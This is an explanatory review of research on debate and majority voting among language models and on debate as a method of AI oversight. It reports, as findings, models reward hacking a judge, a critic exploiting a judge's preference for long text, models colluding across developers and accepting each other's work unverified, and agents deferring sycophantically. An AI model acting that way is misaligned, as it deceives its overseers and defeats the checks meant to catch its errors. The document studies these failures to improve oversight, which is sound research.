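If three models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). A majority vote is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With nine such models, it would be right 73.3% of the time.

If three models are each right 60% of the time and share all their errors, their majority vote is also right 60% of the time, and adding more models with the same errors doesn't improve it. If they always give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, the vote is right 62.4% of the time.

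A fair test of debate has to compare it with this kind of vote, because the models' first answers are available before any discussion starts. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made that comparison with five copies of the same model on seven sets of questions. One copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72%, a vote among five copies 77%, and the best of nine versions of debate 74%. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%.

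Earlier researchers found that debate beat voting, but their software may have misread some of the answers. On grade-school maths problems, debate scored 75% and voting 67% with an older method of extracting answers. When Choi and colleagues made every agent write its final answer in a standard format, debate scored 89% and voting 94%.

### Why discussion can leave average accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, discussion doesn't change the expected share of right answers. Their model works as if each agent had an urn of balls, each standing for one possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own.

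Suppose three copies of a model each have an urn of 10 balls, 6 of which stand for the right answer. On average, 1.8 of their three answers will be right. The expected share of right balls after one round is therefore:

(6 + 1.8) / (10 + 3) = 0.6

The share rises to 9/13 (69%) if all three happen to answer correctly and falls to 6/13 (46%) if all three are wrong. Over many questions these gains and losses cancel out, and mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

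Discussion can even make the vote slightly less accurate. In this example, a vote taken after one round of discussion is right 64.6% of the time, down from 64.8%, because the discussion has made the agents' answers less independent.

The proof assumes that the agents are copies of one model, that they all see each other's answers, and that every answer carries the same weight, however good the reasoning behind it. Choi and colleagues extend it to mixed groups in which all the agents see each other's answers and hold their beliefs equally firmly. Suppose 8 of a strong model's 10 balls stand for the right answer, and 4 of a weak model's 10 do. After one round, the strong model's expected accuracy falls from 80% to 76.7% and the weak model's rises from 40% to 43.3%, so their average stays at 60%.

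The average changes if new answers sway one model less than the other, and whether it rises or falls depends on which model that is. If the strong model has 80 right balls out of 100, new answers barely affect it, and the average rises to 61.5%. If instead the weak model has 40 out of 100 and the strong one still has 8 out of 10, the average falls to 58.5%.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises with discussion if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theorem by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial vote if some response in the pool is strongly consistent with the truth. Both theorems are compatible with the martingale result because they assume that right answers have more influence than wrong ones,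 while the urn model gives them equal influence.

Whether right answers have more influence than wrong ones seems to depend on the model. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B little advantage over voting but gave the newer Qwen3-4B a lasting one. In Choi and colleagues' data, average accuracy was roughly flat on most sets of questions, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that extra rounds did little, while increasing the group from two agents to six raised accuracy on a maths test from 53.4% to 56.6%, though a larger group would also improve a simple vote.

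The best evidence for discussion comes from Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. They ran 6,925 debates, each among three copies of one model, on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The majority answer changed from wrong to right in 804 cases and from right to wrong in 251, so debate raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points over keeping the initial majority answer. Some of that gain may come from having a second attempt at the question, but in a follow-up with reasoning models, agents that debated ended with more right answers than agents that revised their answers privately.

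### Who gives way when the developers differ

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) paired OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models assigned blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. They had up to four rounds to agree and were instructed not to change a verdict solely to reach consensus.

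When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 almost never changed its first verdict. It did so in 3% of its disputes with Claude, while Claude changed its own in 28%. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of the 1,000 disputes, while Gemini changed in 41%. When Claude and Gemini disagreed with each other, they changed their verdicts about equally often, Claude in 34% of disputes and Gemini in 33%.

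When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became the most likely of the three to follow the others' verdicts. It agreed with Claude in the first round nearly 90% of the time when it answered after seeing Claude's verdict, compared with 66% when they answered separately and only about 40% when Claude answered second. Seeing GPT-4.1's verdict therefore seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree. In a statistical model of all the debates, each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 9.2 and Gemini's by 5.2, but left Claude's almost unchanged.

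GPT-4.1 seems to have defended any verdict it had already given and copied the other model's when it had not yet given one. A developer that tested it in only one of these situations would have misjudged how easily another model could sway it. DeepSeek-V3.2 stuck to its own earlier verdicts as much as GPT-4.1 did, but its odds of choosing a verdict halved when another model had already voted for that verdict in the same round.

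Instructions changed how often the models gave way, but not their ranking from most to least flexible. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the three models to value consensus as much as correctness, all of them changed their verdicts more often, and GPT-4.1 was still the least flexible. The models didn't agree more often, apparently because they sometimes switched to different verdicts instead of the same one.

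These disputes have no right answers, so giving way was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested mixed groups on questions that do have right answers. The groups of three combined OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral's Mistral-7B, all small models that newer ones have since replaced. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, with two rounds of discussion, and repeated this five times.

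Answering alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 75% on common sense, 83% on general knowledge and 93% on maths, while Llama scored 57%, 56% and 76%, and Mistral scored 42%, 34% and 34%. This table shows the accuracy of each mixed group's vote before and after discussion.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
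| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

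Accuracy fell in 15 of the 21 cases, including some in which the stronger model had the majority. The clearest example was the group of two Llamas and one Mistral, which lost 7 to 8 points on every test. Three copies of Llama lost 3 to 4 points, so replacing one of them with a weaker model roughly doubled the loss. The group of two GPTs and one Mistral also lost accuracy on every test, but by no more than 2.2 points, which could be chance.

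Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else in the group had given it. Telling them they would earn a payoff for each correct answer didn't help.

Mixing models from different developers doesn't seem to have caused the harm from discussion. Discussion changed the seven mixed groups' average accuracy by −3.4 points on common sense, −3.2 on general knowledge and +0.4 on maths. The average changes for the three single-model groups were −3.4, −4.1 and −0.1. Each model filled a third of the places across each set of groups, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

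Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied sycophancy between agents, meaning that they agree too readily at the expense of the task. They used two larger and more evenly matched models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Their main measure, the "disagreement collapse rate", is how often the group fails to agree unanimously on the right answer when the agents initially disagree and at least one of them is right.

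On MMLU-Pro, the rate was 63% for two Qwens, 62% for two Llamas and 55% for one of each. In groups of three, two Qwens and a Llama had the lowest rate, 27%, and the highest accuracy. Their accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 72.1% for three Qwens and 65.2% for three Llamas. On common-sense questions, mixing had little effect in groups of three, and the mixed pair was less accurate than two Qwens or two Llamas.

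The measure's name is slightly misleading because it counts a group that is still arguing at the end as a collapse, so it can't show by itself how often agents gave way. Yao and colleagues tested sycophancy more directly by prompting agents to be anything from "troublemakers" to "peacemakers". Without a judge, groups did worst when every agent was a peacemaker and best when they contained both types.

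### Separating deference from persuasion and chance

An agent may change its answer because another agent persuaded it, because it deferred, or because it would have answered differently the second time anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by giving each agent three versions of the second round. In one, the agent reconsidered its answer alone. In another, it saw the other agents' answers without their reasoning, and in the last it saw both the answers and the reasoning.

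The agents were five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so no group combined models from different developers. They disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. Eight of these questions had no second-round records, and the other 1,040 gave 5,200 cases of one agent answering one question. The table leaves out cases in which the agent never changed its answer, along with a few others that fit none of the rows.

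| When the agent changed its answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after reading others' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents changed their answers without any outside influence in 37% of all cases. Among the agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 29% adopted another agent's answer without seeing any argument for it, which is the closest measure of deference here. Reasoning persuaded agents less often and didn't clearly help, since it led them from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right.

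Deferring to an answer alone can be reasonable, because four other attempts at a question are evidence. When at least one other agent was right, agents that started out wrong switched to the right answer 33% of the time. Agents that started with the right answer abandoned it 24% of the time, after an adjustment for how many others agreed with them.

Agents that saw the others' reasoning answered 46% of the disputed questions correctly, compared with 42% when they reconsidered alone. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time either way, and the full discussion used 57% more tokens, the units of text that users pay for. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) similarly found that, in groups of ten copies of small models, debate was no more accurate than private self-correction and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

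Models differ widely in how often they change their answers at random. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. In comparisons between developers, a model can therefore appear more deferential only because it is less consistent. Sachdeva and van Nuenen did not include a control in which models reconsidered alone, so some of the verdicts that Claude and Gemini changed might have changed anyway.

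How often models change their answers is also a poor guide to whether the changes do harm. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but groups of Llamas lost a correct majority about four times as often (8.5% compared with 2.2%). The rate of losing a correct majority was 0% for DeepSeek, 0.3% for Google, 1.5% for OpenAI, 10% for Microsoft's Phi and 25% for Alibaba's Qwen. The choice of model within one developer's range mattered at least as much as the choice of developer, since the six Qwen models ranged from 5% to 48%.

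Agents may also settle on a new answer before they reason about it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3.5-9B choose an answer before writing its explanation. When the model eventually changed its answer, this early choice already matched the new one in 65% of cases in debate, compared with 22% when it reflected alone. Across the models they tested, debate left agents unanimously wrong 3 to 7 percentage points more often than private reflection did.

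Friendly words are a weak sign that an agent has changed its mind. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had single-model groups and mixed groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and an open-weight model called Inkling discuss 50 opinion questions. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 71–96% of their replies, compared with 10–19% for agents told to be hostile. Agents ended with their first choice in more than 90% of cases, whatever the tone or mix of models.

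These models gave way much less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had in the Reddit disputes. This may be because newer models are firmer, but the questions and instructions also differed. Mixed pairs openly disagreed more often than two copies of the same model, choosing "leaning disagree" in 44% of hostile replies compared with 12%. Both kinds of pair rarely changed their answers, and did so at about the same rate.

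### Do different developers' models make the same mistakes?

Combining models from different developers should improve a vote if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked whether models do, using existing answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a Stanford collection covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a collection of 349 models from Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

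Two models from the same developer were more likely to match in this way, by 2.2 percentage points in the Stanford collection and 6.6 in the Hugging Face one, after accounting for accuracy. In the Stanford collection, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also matched about 13 points more often than two average models. The best models from rival developers may therefore have more mistakes in common than their weaker ones do.

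Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

A model that judges other models' answers can also pass on these shared mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same developer. It marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A debate that ends with a judge's decision could have the same weakness.

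Later work on forecasting found even closer links. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this applies to humans too.

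If models' answers to ordinary questions were this closely linked, a majority vote across developers would be only slightly more accurate than a single model. Suppose three models are each right 60% of the time, always give the same answer on 77% of questions, and answer independently on the rest. Their majority vote would be right 61.1% of the time, a gain of 1.1 points over one model, compared with 4.8 points if all their answers were independent.

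### When mixing developers helps

Zhang, Cui and colleagues make the main case for mixing models. They first tested five debate methods with four models on nine sets of questions, including programming tasks. Each method beat a single model told to think step by step in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and question set. They then changed the methods so that each answer came from either GPT-4o-mini or Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, chosen at random.

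With the simplest method, the mixed group averaged 76.7%, compared with 74.3% for a group of GPTs and 69.9% for a group of Llamas. Zhang, Cui and colleagues report a 6.4% improvement, measured against the average of the two single-model groups. The gain over the better group was 2.4 percentage points. With two other methods it was 2.3 and 0.3 points, and with the most complicated method the mixed group scored 1.7 points lower.

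The best mixed group also did no better than GPT-4o-mini alone. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same nine tests with one answer per question, while the group used six answers. The comparison is a little unfair to the group, because its agents weren't told to think step by step. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that adding this instruction improved mixed debates too.

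Mixing helped mainly on questions that one model's group got right and the other's got wrong. These were common because the two models had different strengths. Llama groups scored 10 points higher than GPT groups on general knowledge, while GPT groups scored 18 points higher on a difficult maths test. In the groups that Wynn and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini was far better than its partners at everything, so they could do much less to improve its answers.

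A weak model can make a group less accurate even if the other models don't change their answers because of it. Suppose three independent models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so that their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If a model that guesses at random replaces one of them, the majority is right only 80% of the time, which is no better than one strong model alone. If the strong models also switch to the weak model's answers, the group does even worse.

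The results from Yao and colleagues fit this explanation. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 66% alone and Llama-3.3-70B scored 63%, and groups of three that combined them scored about 3 points above a weighted average of the single-model groups' scores. Mixing developers therefore seems most useful when the models are about equally good overall but good at different things. Such models may become harder to find if, as Kim and colleagues found, more accurate models share more of their mistakes.

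Mixing models can also be useful when the aim is to hear several views rather than find one right answer. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) had seven evaluators with different assigned values, such as security or simplicity, read a debate about a policy and rank three options without seeing each other's rankings. Their first choices were much less concentrated on one option when small models from five organisations filled the seven roles than when copies of one model did. A measure of this concentration fell from 71% to 46% for a child-welfare policy and from 46% to 23% for a housing policy.

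Sela gave each model the role its earlier answers fit best, which alone would have spread the choices out somewhat. Assigning the same models to roles at random would show how much of the effect came from mixing.

### Knowing who gave an answer

Models respond differently to an answer depending on whether it is labeled as their own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) paired copies of the same model and measured how often an agent switched to its partner's answer and how often it kept its own. Both rates varied systematically with the labels showing whose answer was whose. The paper proposes removing the labels so that an agent can't tell its own earlier answer from its partner's.

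Batra and colleagues tested the same effect by changing only the supposed source of a text. Attributing the text to the agent reading it, instead of to another agent, substantially changed its influence. An agent's willingness to give way therefore depends partly on who supposedly made the argument, regardless of the argument's quality. This may help explain why GPT-4.1 defended verdicts it had already given but readily copied Claude's when it had given none.

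Neither experiment named the other model's developer, so neither tested whether a GPT agent would defer more readily to an answer labelled "Claude" than to the same answer labelled "DeepSeek". Wynn and colleagues' prompts referred only to "other agents", so a developer's reputation probably doesn't explain who gave way in those groups, unless the models recognised each other's writing style.

A direct test would show a model the same answer and reasoning several times, changing only the developer's name and leaving it out once. It would also include false labels, such as a Claude answer presented as Gemini's, to separate the effect of the name from that of the writing style. If names mattered, they would be easy to hide, because the software that passes answers between agents controls what each one sees.

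## Opposing debaters from different developers before a judge

In oversight by debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions whose answers people can't find, or even check, without help. Unlike models that answer a question together, each debater wins only if the other loses.

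### How a weak judge could check a strong debater

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the Alaska debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge learns both facts because each debater needed one of them to win.

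The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting, but use a counting problem to explain why it might be. Suppose a debater gives a false figure for the number of primes below a million. The judge can't count them all, but can add two figures and check whether a single number is prime.

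1. The debater splits the range in half and gives a count for each half.
2. If the total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and the opponent points to it.
3. The debater splits that half again, and the process repeats.

After about 20 splits, the two sides disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers are quick to check.

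Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them, whereas a debater using words can also misstate the evidence.

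The plan was to train debaters through self-play, partly because two copies of one model are equally capable. Models from different developers may not be, so pairing them needs some other benefit to justify it.

### Tests with and without hidden evidence

Many early tests of debate used questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. Judges did better with debate when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. Because the debaters' advantage over the judge was knowledge of the text, the experiment did not test what happens when people or models differ in their skill at reasoning and persuasion.

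*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text they could not see. Making the debaters more persuasive further improved the judges' accuracy.

Some of that benefit may come from debaters quoting passages the judge hasn't seen. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat direct answering when only the debaters could read the article, but results on the other tasks were mixed, and extra turns of debate did not help significantly. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger.

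### Copies of one model before people and weaker models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

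Among 92 people, reading a debate raised the share who chose the right answer from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single consultant, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This supports debate over consultancy, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

The results for AI judges were less encouraging. This table covers judges that had no instructions to hold a particular belief.

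| Judge | Developer | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Google | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Oversight by debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer alone, but most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could worsen more of their answers than it could improve.

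*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used harder problems: 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. One copy of a model proposed a solution, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model from the same developer judged whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the judges' scores by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for pairings from Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, though the Alibaba gain fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The score weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. Debate made no clear difference with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models or with a pairing of smaller Alibaba models.

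Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% when a critic was present. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

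Debate can also provide a training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on maths problems, with the smaller Flash Lite judging whether each solution deserved a reward. Without a critic, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, which is known as reward hacking. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the same model also played a critic that earned points whenever the judge rejected a solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training with rewards based on the true answers produced an accuracy of 77.3%.

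All three experiments used one model for both debaters, as did *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The case for using debaters from different developers therefore rests on theory and indirect evidence.

### What a second developer could add

Two copies of a model know the same things. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, built a mathematical model in which the benefit of debate depends entirely on what one debater knows and the other doesn't. Let *K* be the score, from 0 to 1, that the better debater's best answer would get without a debate. Let *p* be the value of the other debater's private knowledge, meaning relevant things the better debater doesn't know. The gain from debate is then:

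gain = √(*K*² + *p*²) − *K*

If *K* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.1, the gain is only 0.006, which would hardly justify a debate. If *p* is 0.6, the gain is 0.2, so six times as much private knowledge gives about 32 times the benefit. For two copies of the same model, *p* is 0, so the gain is also 0.

The last result seems to conflict with the experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, where a second copy of the same model did help. The judges probably explain the difference. Young assumes that the judge scores every answer perfectly, so debate can help only by producing a better answer. The judges in the experiments made mistakes, so a critic could help by pointing out an error that its copy could also have noticed. Young's result therefore explains what a second developer might add but doesn't show that copies are useless.

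Models from different developers don't necessarily have different knowledge, because they are trained on much of the same public text. Young suggests that the most natural pair would be models specialised in different fields, such as medicine and law. A medical model and a legal model from one developer might complement each other better than flagship models from two rival developers.

Young also predicts that the number of useful rounds depends on how many separate things one debater knows and the other doesn't. Two versions of the same base model should need only a short debate, while models with different pretraining might benefit from a longer one. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals in their experiments, which is consistent with this prediction, though a judge that had already checked the critic's objection might not have needed rebuttals anyway.

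Competition can also stop debaters from combining what they know. Suppose the best answer requires knowledge from both debaters and scores 1, while the best answer they can reach without cooperating scores 0.7. Each debater receives the answer's score, plus a bonus if it pushes its own case. If the bonus is more than 0.3, a debater earns a higher total by holding back than by cooperating, and the debate ends with the 0.7 answer. An overseer who strengthens the rivalry to expose lies may therefore miss answers that neither model could find alone.

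Differing blind spots are another reason to mix developers. If debaters choose their own positions and both make the same mistake, nobody argues for the right answer. Assigning opposite sides helps only if the right answer is one of the two options. According to Young, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that model diversity improves oversight, but that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice results pointed the same way, so the best available debaters may also share the most blind spots.

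Debaters from rival developers may have less reason to protect each other. Two copies of a model would share any hidden aim it had picked up in training, and they might prefer keeping that aim secret to winning a debate. A rival's model is less likely to have exactly the same aim. But models from different developers can find a common interest, as when Claude Opus 4.6 recruited Google's and OpenAI's models into its vending cartel. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, found that models checking each other's work can come to accept it without verifying it, even when different developers made them.

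A mixed pair might improve results because the added model is stronger, not because it is different. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) studied models that discuss a question with each other, without a separate judge. The gain from a new partner was roughly proportional to its lead on the task multiplied by how much of that lead the other model absorbed. When the influential partner was told to mislead, the gain vanished, and the group could do worse than one made up of a single model. An overseer who brings in a strong outside debater faces the same risk.

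### When one debater is more persuasive

A simple model shows how unequal skill can outweigh the benefits of a mixed pair. Let *t* be the advantage that a debater gets from defending the truth, and *s* the honest side's lead in persuasive skill, which is negative if the honest side is less skilled. The judge is right with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−(*t* + *s*)))

When *t* is 1 and the debaters are equally skilled, the judge is right 73% of the time. In the next table, *t* stays at 1 while the gap in skill grows. The last column assumes that a coin toss decides which debater defends the truth.

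| Gap in skill | Stronger debater is honest | Weaker debater is honest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 72% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |

A small gap in skill barely lowers the judge's average accuracy, but a gap of 2 lowers it by 12 percentage points. To offset that loss, a mixed pair's different knowledge would have to raise *t* from 1 to about 1.9. Even then, the judge would be wrong slightly more often than right when the weaker debater defended the truth.

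In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how far rhetoric can sway human judges. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some versions, one side used a persuasive tactic: anchoring the judge on an early claim, reasoning with fallacies, using jargon or writing more. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

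On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect might have been smaller without that filter.

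If the debates were otherwise evenly balanced, an 8.6-point shift would correspond to a skill gap of about 0.35. With *t* at 1, the judge would be right 79% of the time when the honest side used the tactic and 66% when the dishonest side did, an average of just under 73%. A gap of 2 is nearly six times as large, so the 61% figure applies to a severe mismatch rather than to the effect of a few rhetorical tricks. Nobody has measured the skill gap between two developers' flagship models in a debate like this.

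Even between copies of one model, a difference in roles can give one side an advantage. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues set no limit on the critic's length in their first runs. Its criticisms grew much longer, and it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain its criticisms. A debate between two developers' models may need such a limit even when the roles are symmetrical, if one model writes more than the other.

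An overseer can stop a constant gap in skill from deciding the answer by running each debate twice with the sides swapped. Suppose *t* is 1, the gap is 2, and the judge reaches its two verdicts independently. Both verdicts will be right 26% of the time, both will be wrong 3% of the time, and they will conflict the other 71%. When they agree, they will be right 88% of the time. That figure would be the same for two equally skilled debaters, but the verdicts would agree on 61% of questions instead of 29%, so the skill gap leaves more questions unresolved.

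The developer's name is also a poor guide to whether two debaters are evenly matched. In *PieArena*, OpenAI's models placed first and twelfth as negotiators, and rankings changed with the type of negotiation. Two models that are evenly matched in a debate about medicine may be badly mismatched in one about software.

### Debaters that agree and judges that take sides

Models trained to be helpful and truthful may not keep defending a position they are assigned. Carro and colleagues required both copies of Opus 4.5 to follow a consistent line of argument, because the copies might otherwise have drifted towards the same position in different words, leaving the judge little to choose between.

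In a mixed pair, convergence could also come mostly from one side. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its verdicts on everyday disputes much more often than GPT-4.1 did when the two answered at the same time. If one debater is more inclined to defer, a judge may mistake its concessions for evidence that the other side is right.

Expressions of agreement are also less reliable in mixed pairs. In Qian's discussions of opinion questions, a model sometimes replied to a mild objection by saying it strongly agreed. In pairs from a single developer, the model then changed its answer every time, but in mixed pairs it did so in only 55% of cases. A judge who reads only the replies could therefore count a concession when the debater hasn't changed its answer. Qian also found that an objection could weaken a model's support for its earlier argument without changing its answer. After an objection, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B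 lowered its rating of its own earlier text from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while the open-weight model Inkling rarely changed its rating.

Both debaters may also predict that they will win. Only one can, so their estimated chances of winning should add up to 100%. If each estimates 75%, their combined estimate is 50 points too high. Two copies of the same model will probably exaggerate to a similar degree, so neither gains an advantage. But if one developer trains its models to sound certain and another trains them to express doubt, a judge who rewards confidence will favour the first developer's model. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the human judges' confidence was more useful. Those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, though they made up only 28% of the sample.

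An AI judge may also prefer arguments that resemble its own. Goel and colleagues found that model judges favour models similar to themselves, and Kim and colleagues found that model graders overrate weaker models from the same developer. This preference gives neither side an advantage in a debate between two copies of the same model. In a mixed pair, a Claude judge might favour the Claude debater, which would have the same effect as making that debater more skilled. Hiding the debaters' names may not prevent this if the judge responds to style or shared assumptions.

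Choosing a judge from a third developer would remove the most obvious favouritism, and a panel could remove more. Carro and colleagues tried panels of seven AI judges, some made up only of Claude Sonnet 4 and others mixing models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They told three or four judges in each panel to believe something false about the topic, and the rest to believe the truth. After reading a debate, the judges discussed it. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the Claude panels' accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be chance. Outnumbered judges in the Claude panels abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, but those in the mixed panels abandoned wrong answers more often.

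The mixed panels also had more varied assigned personalities, so the mix of developers may not explain the whole improvement. Just adding up judges' verdicts may improve accuracy less. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel combined two of Microsoft's Phi models with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. The gain was small because the top judges made many of the same mistakes.

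### What to measure before relying on a mixed pair

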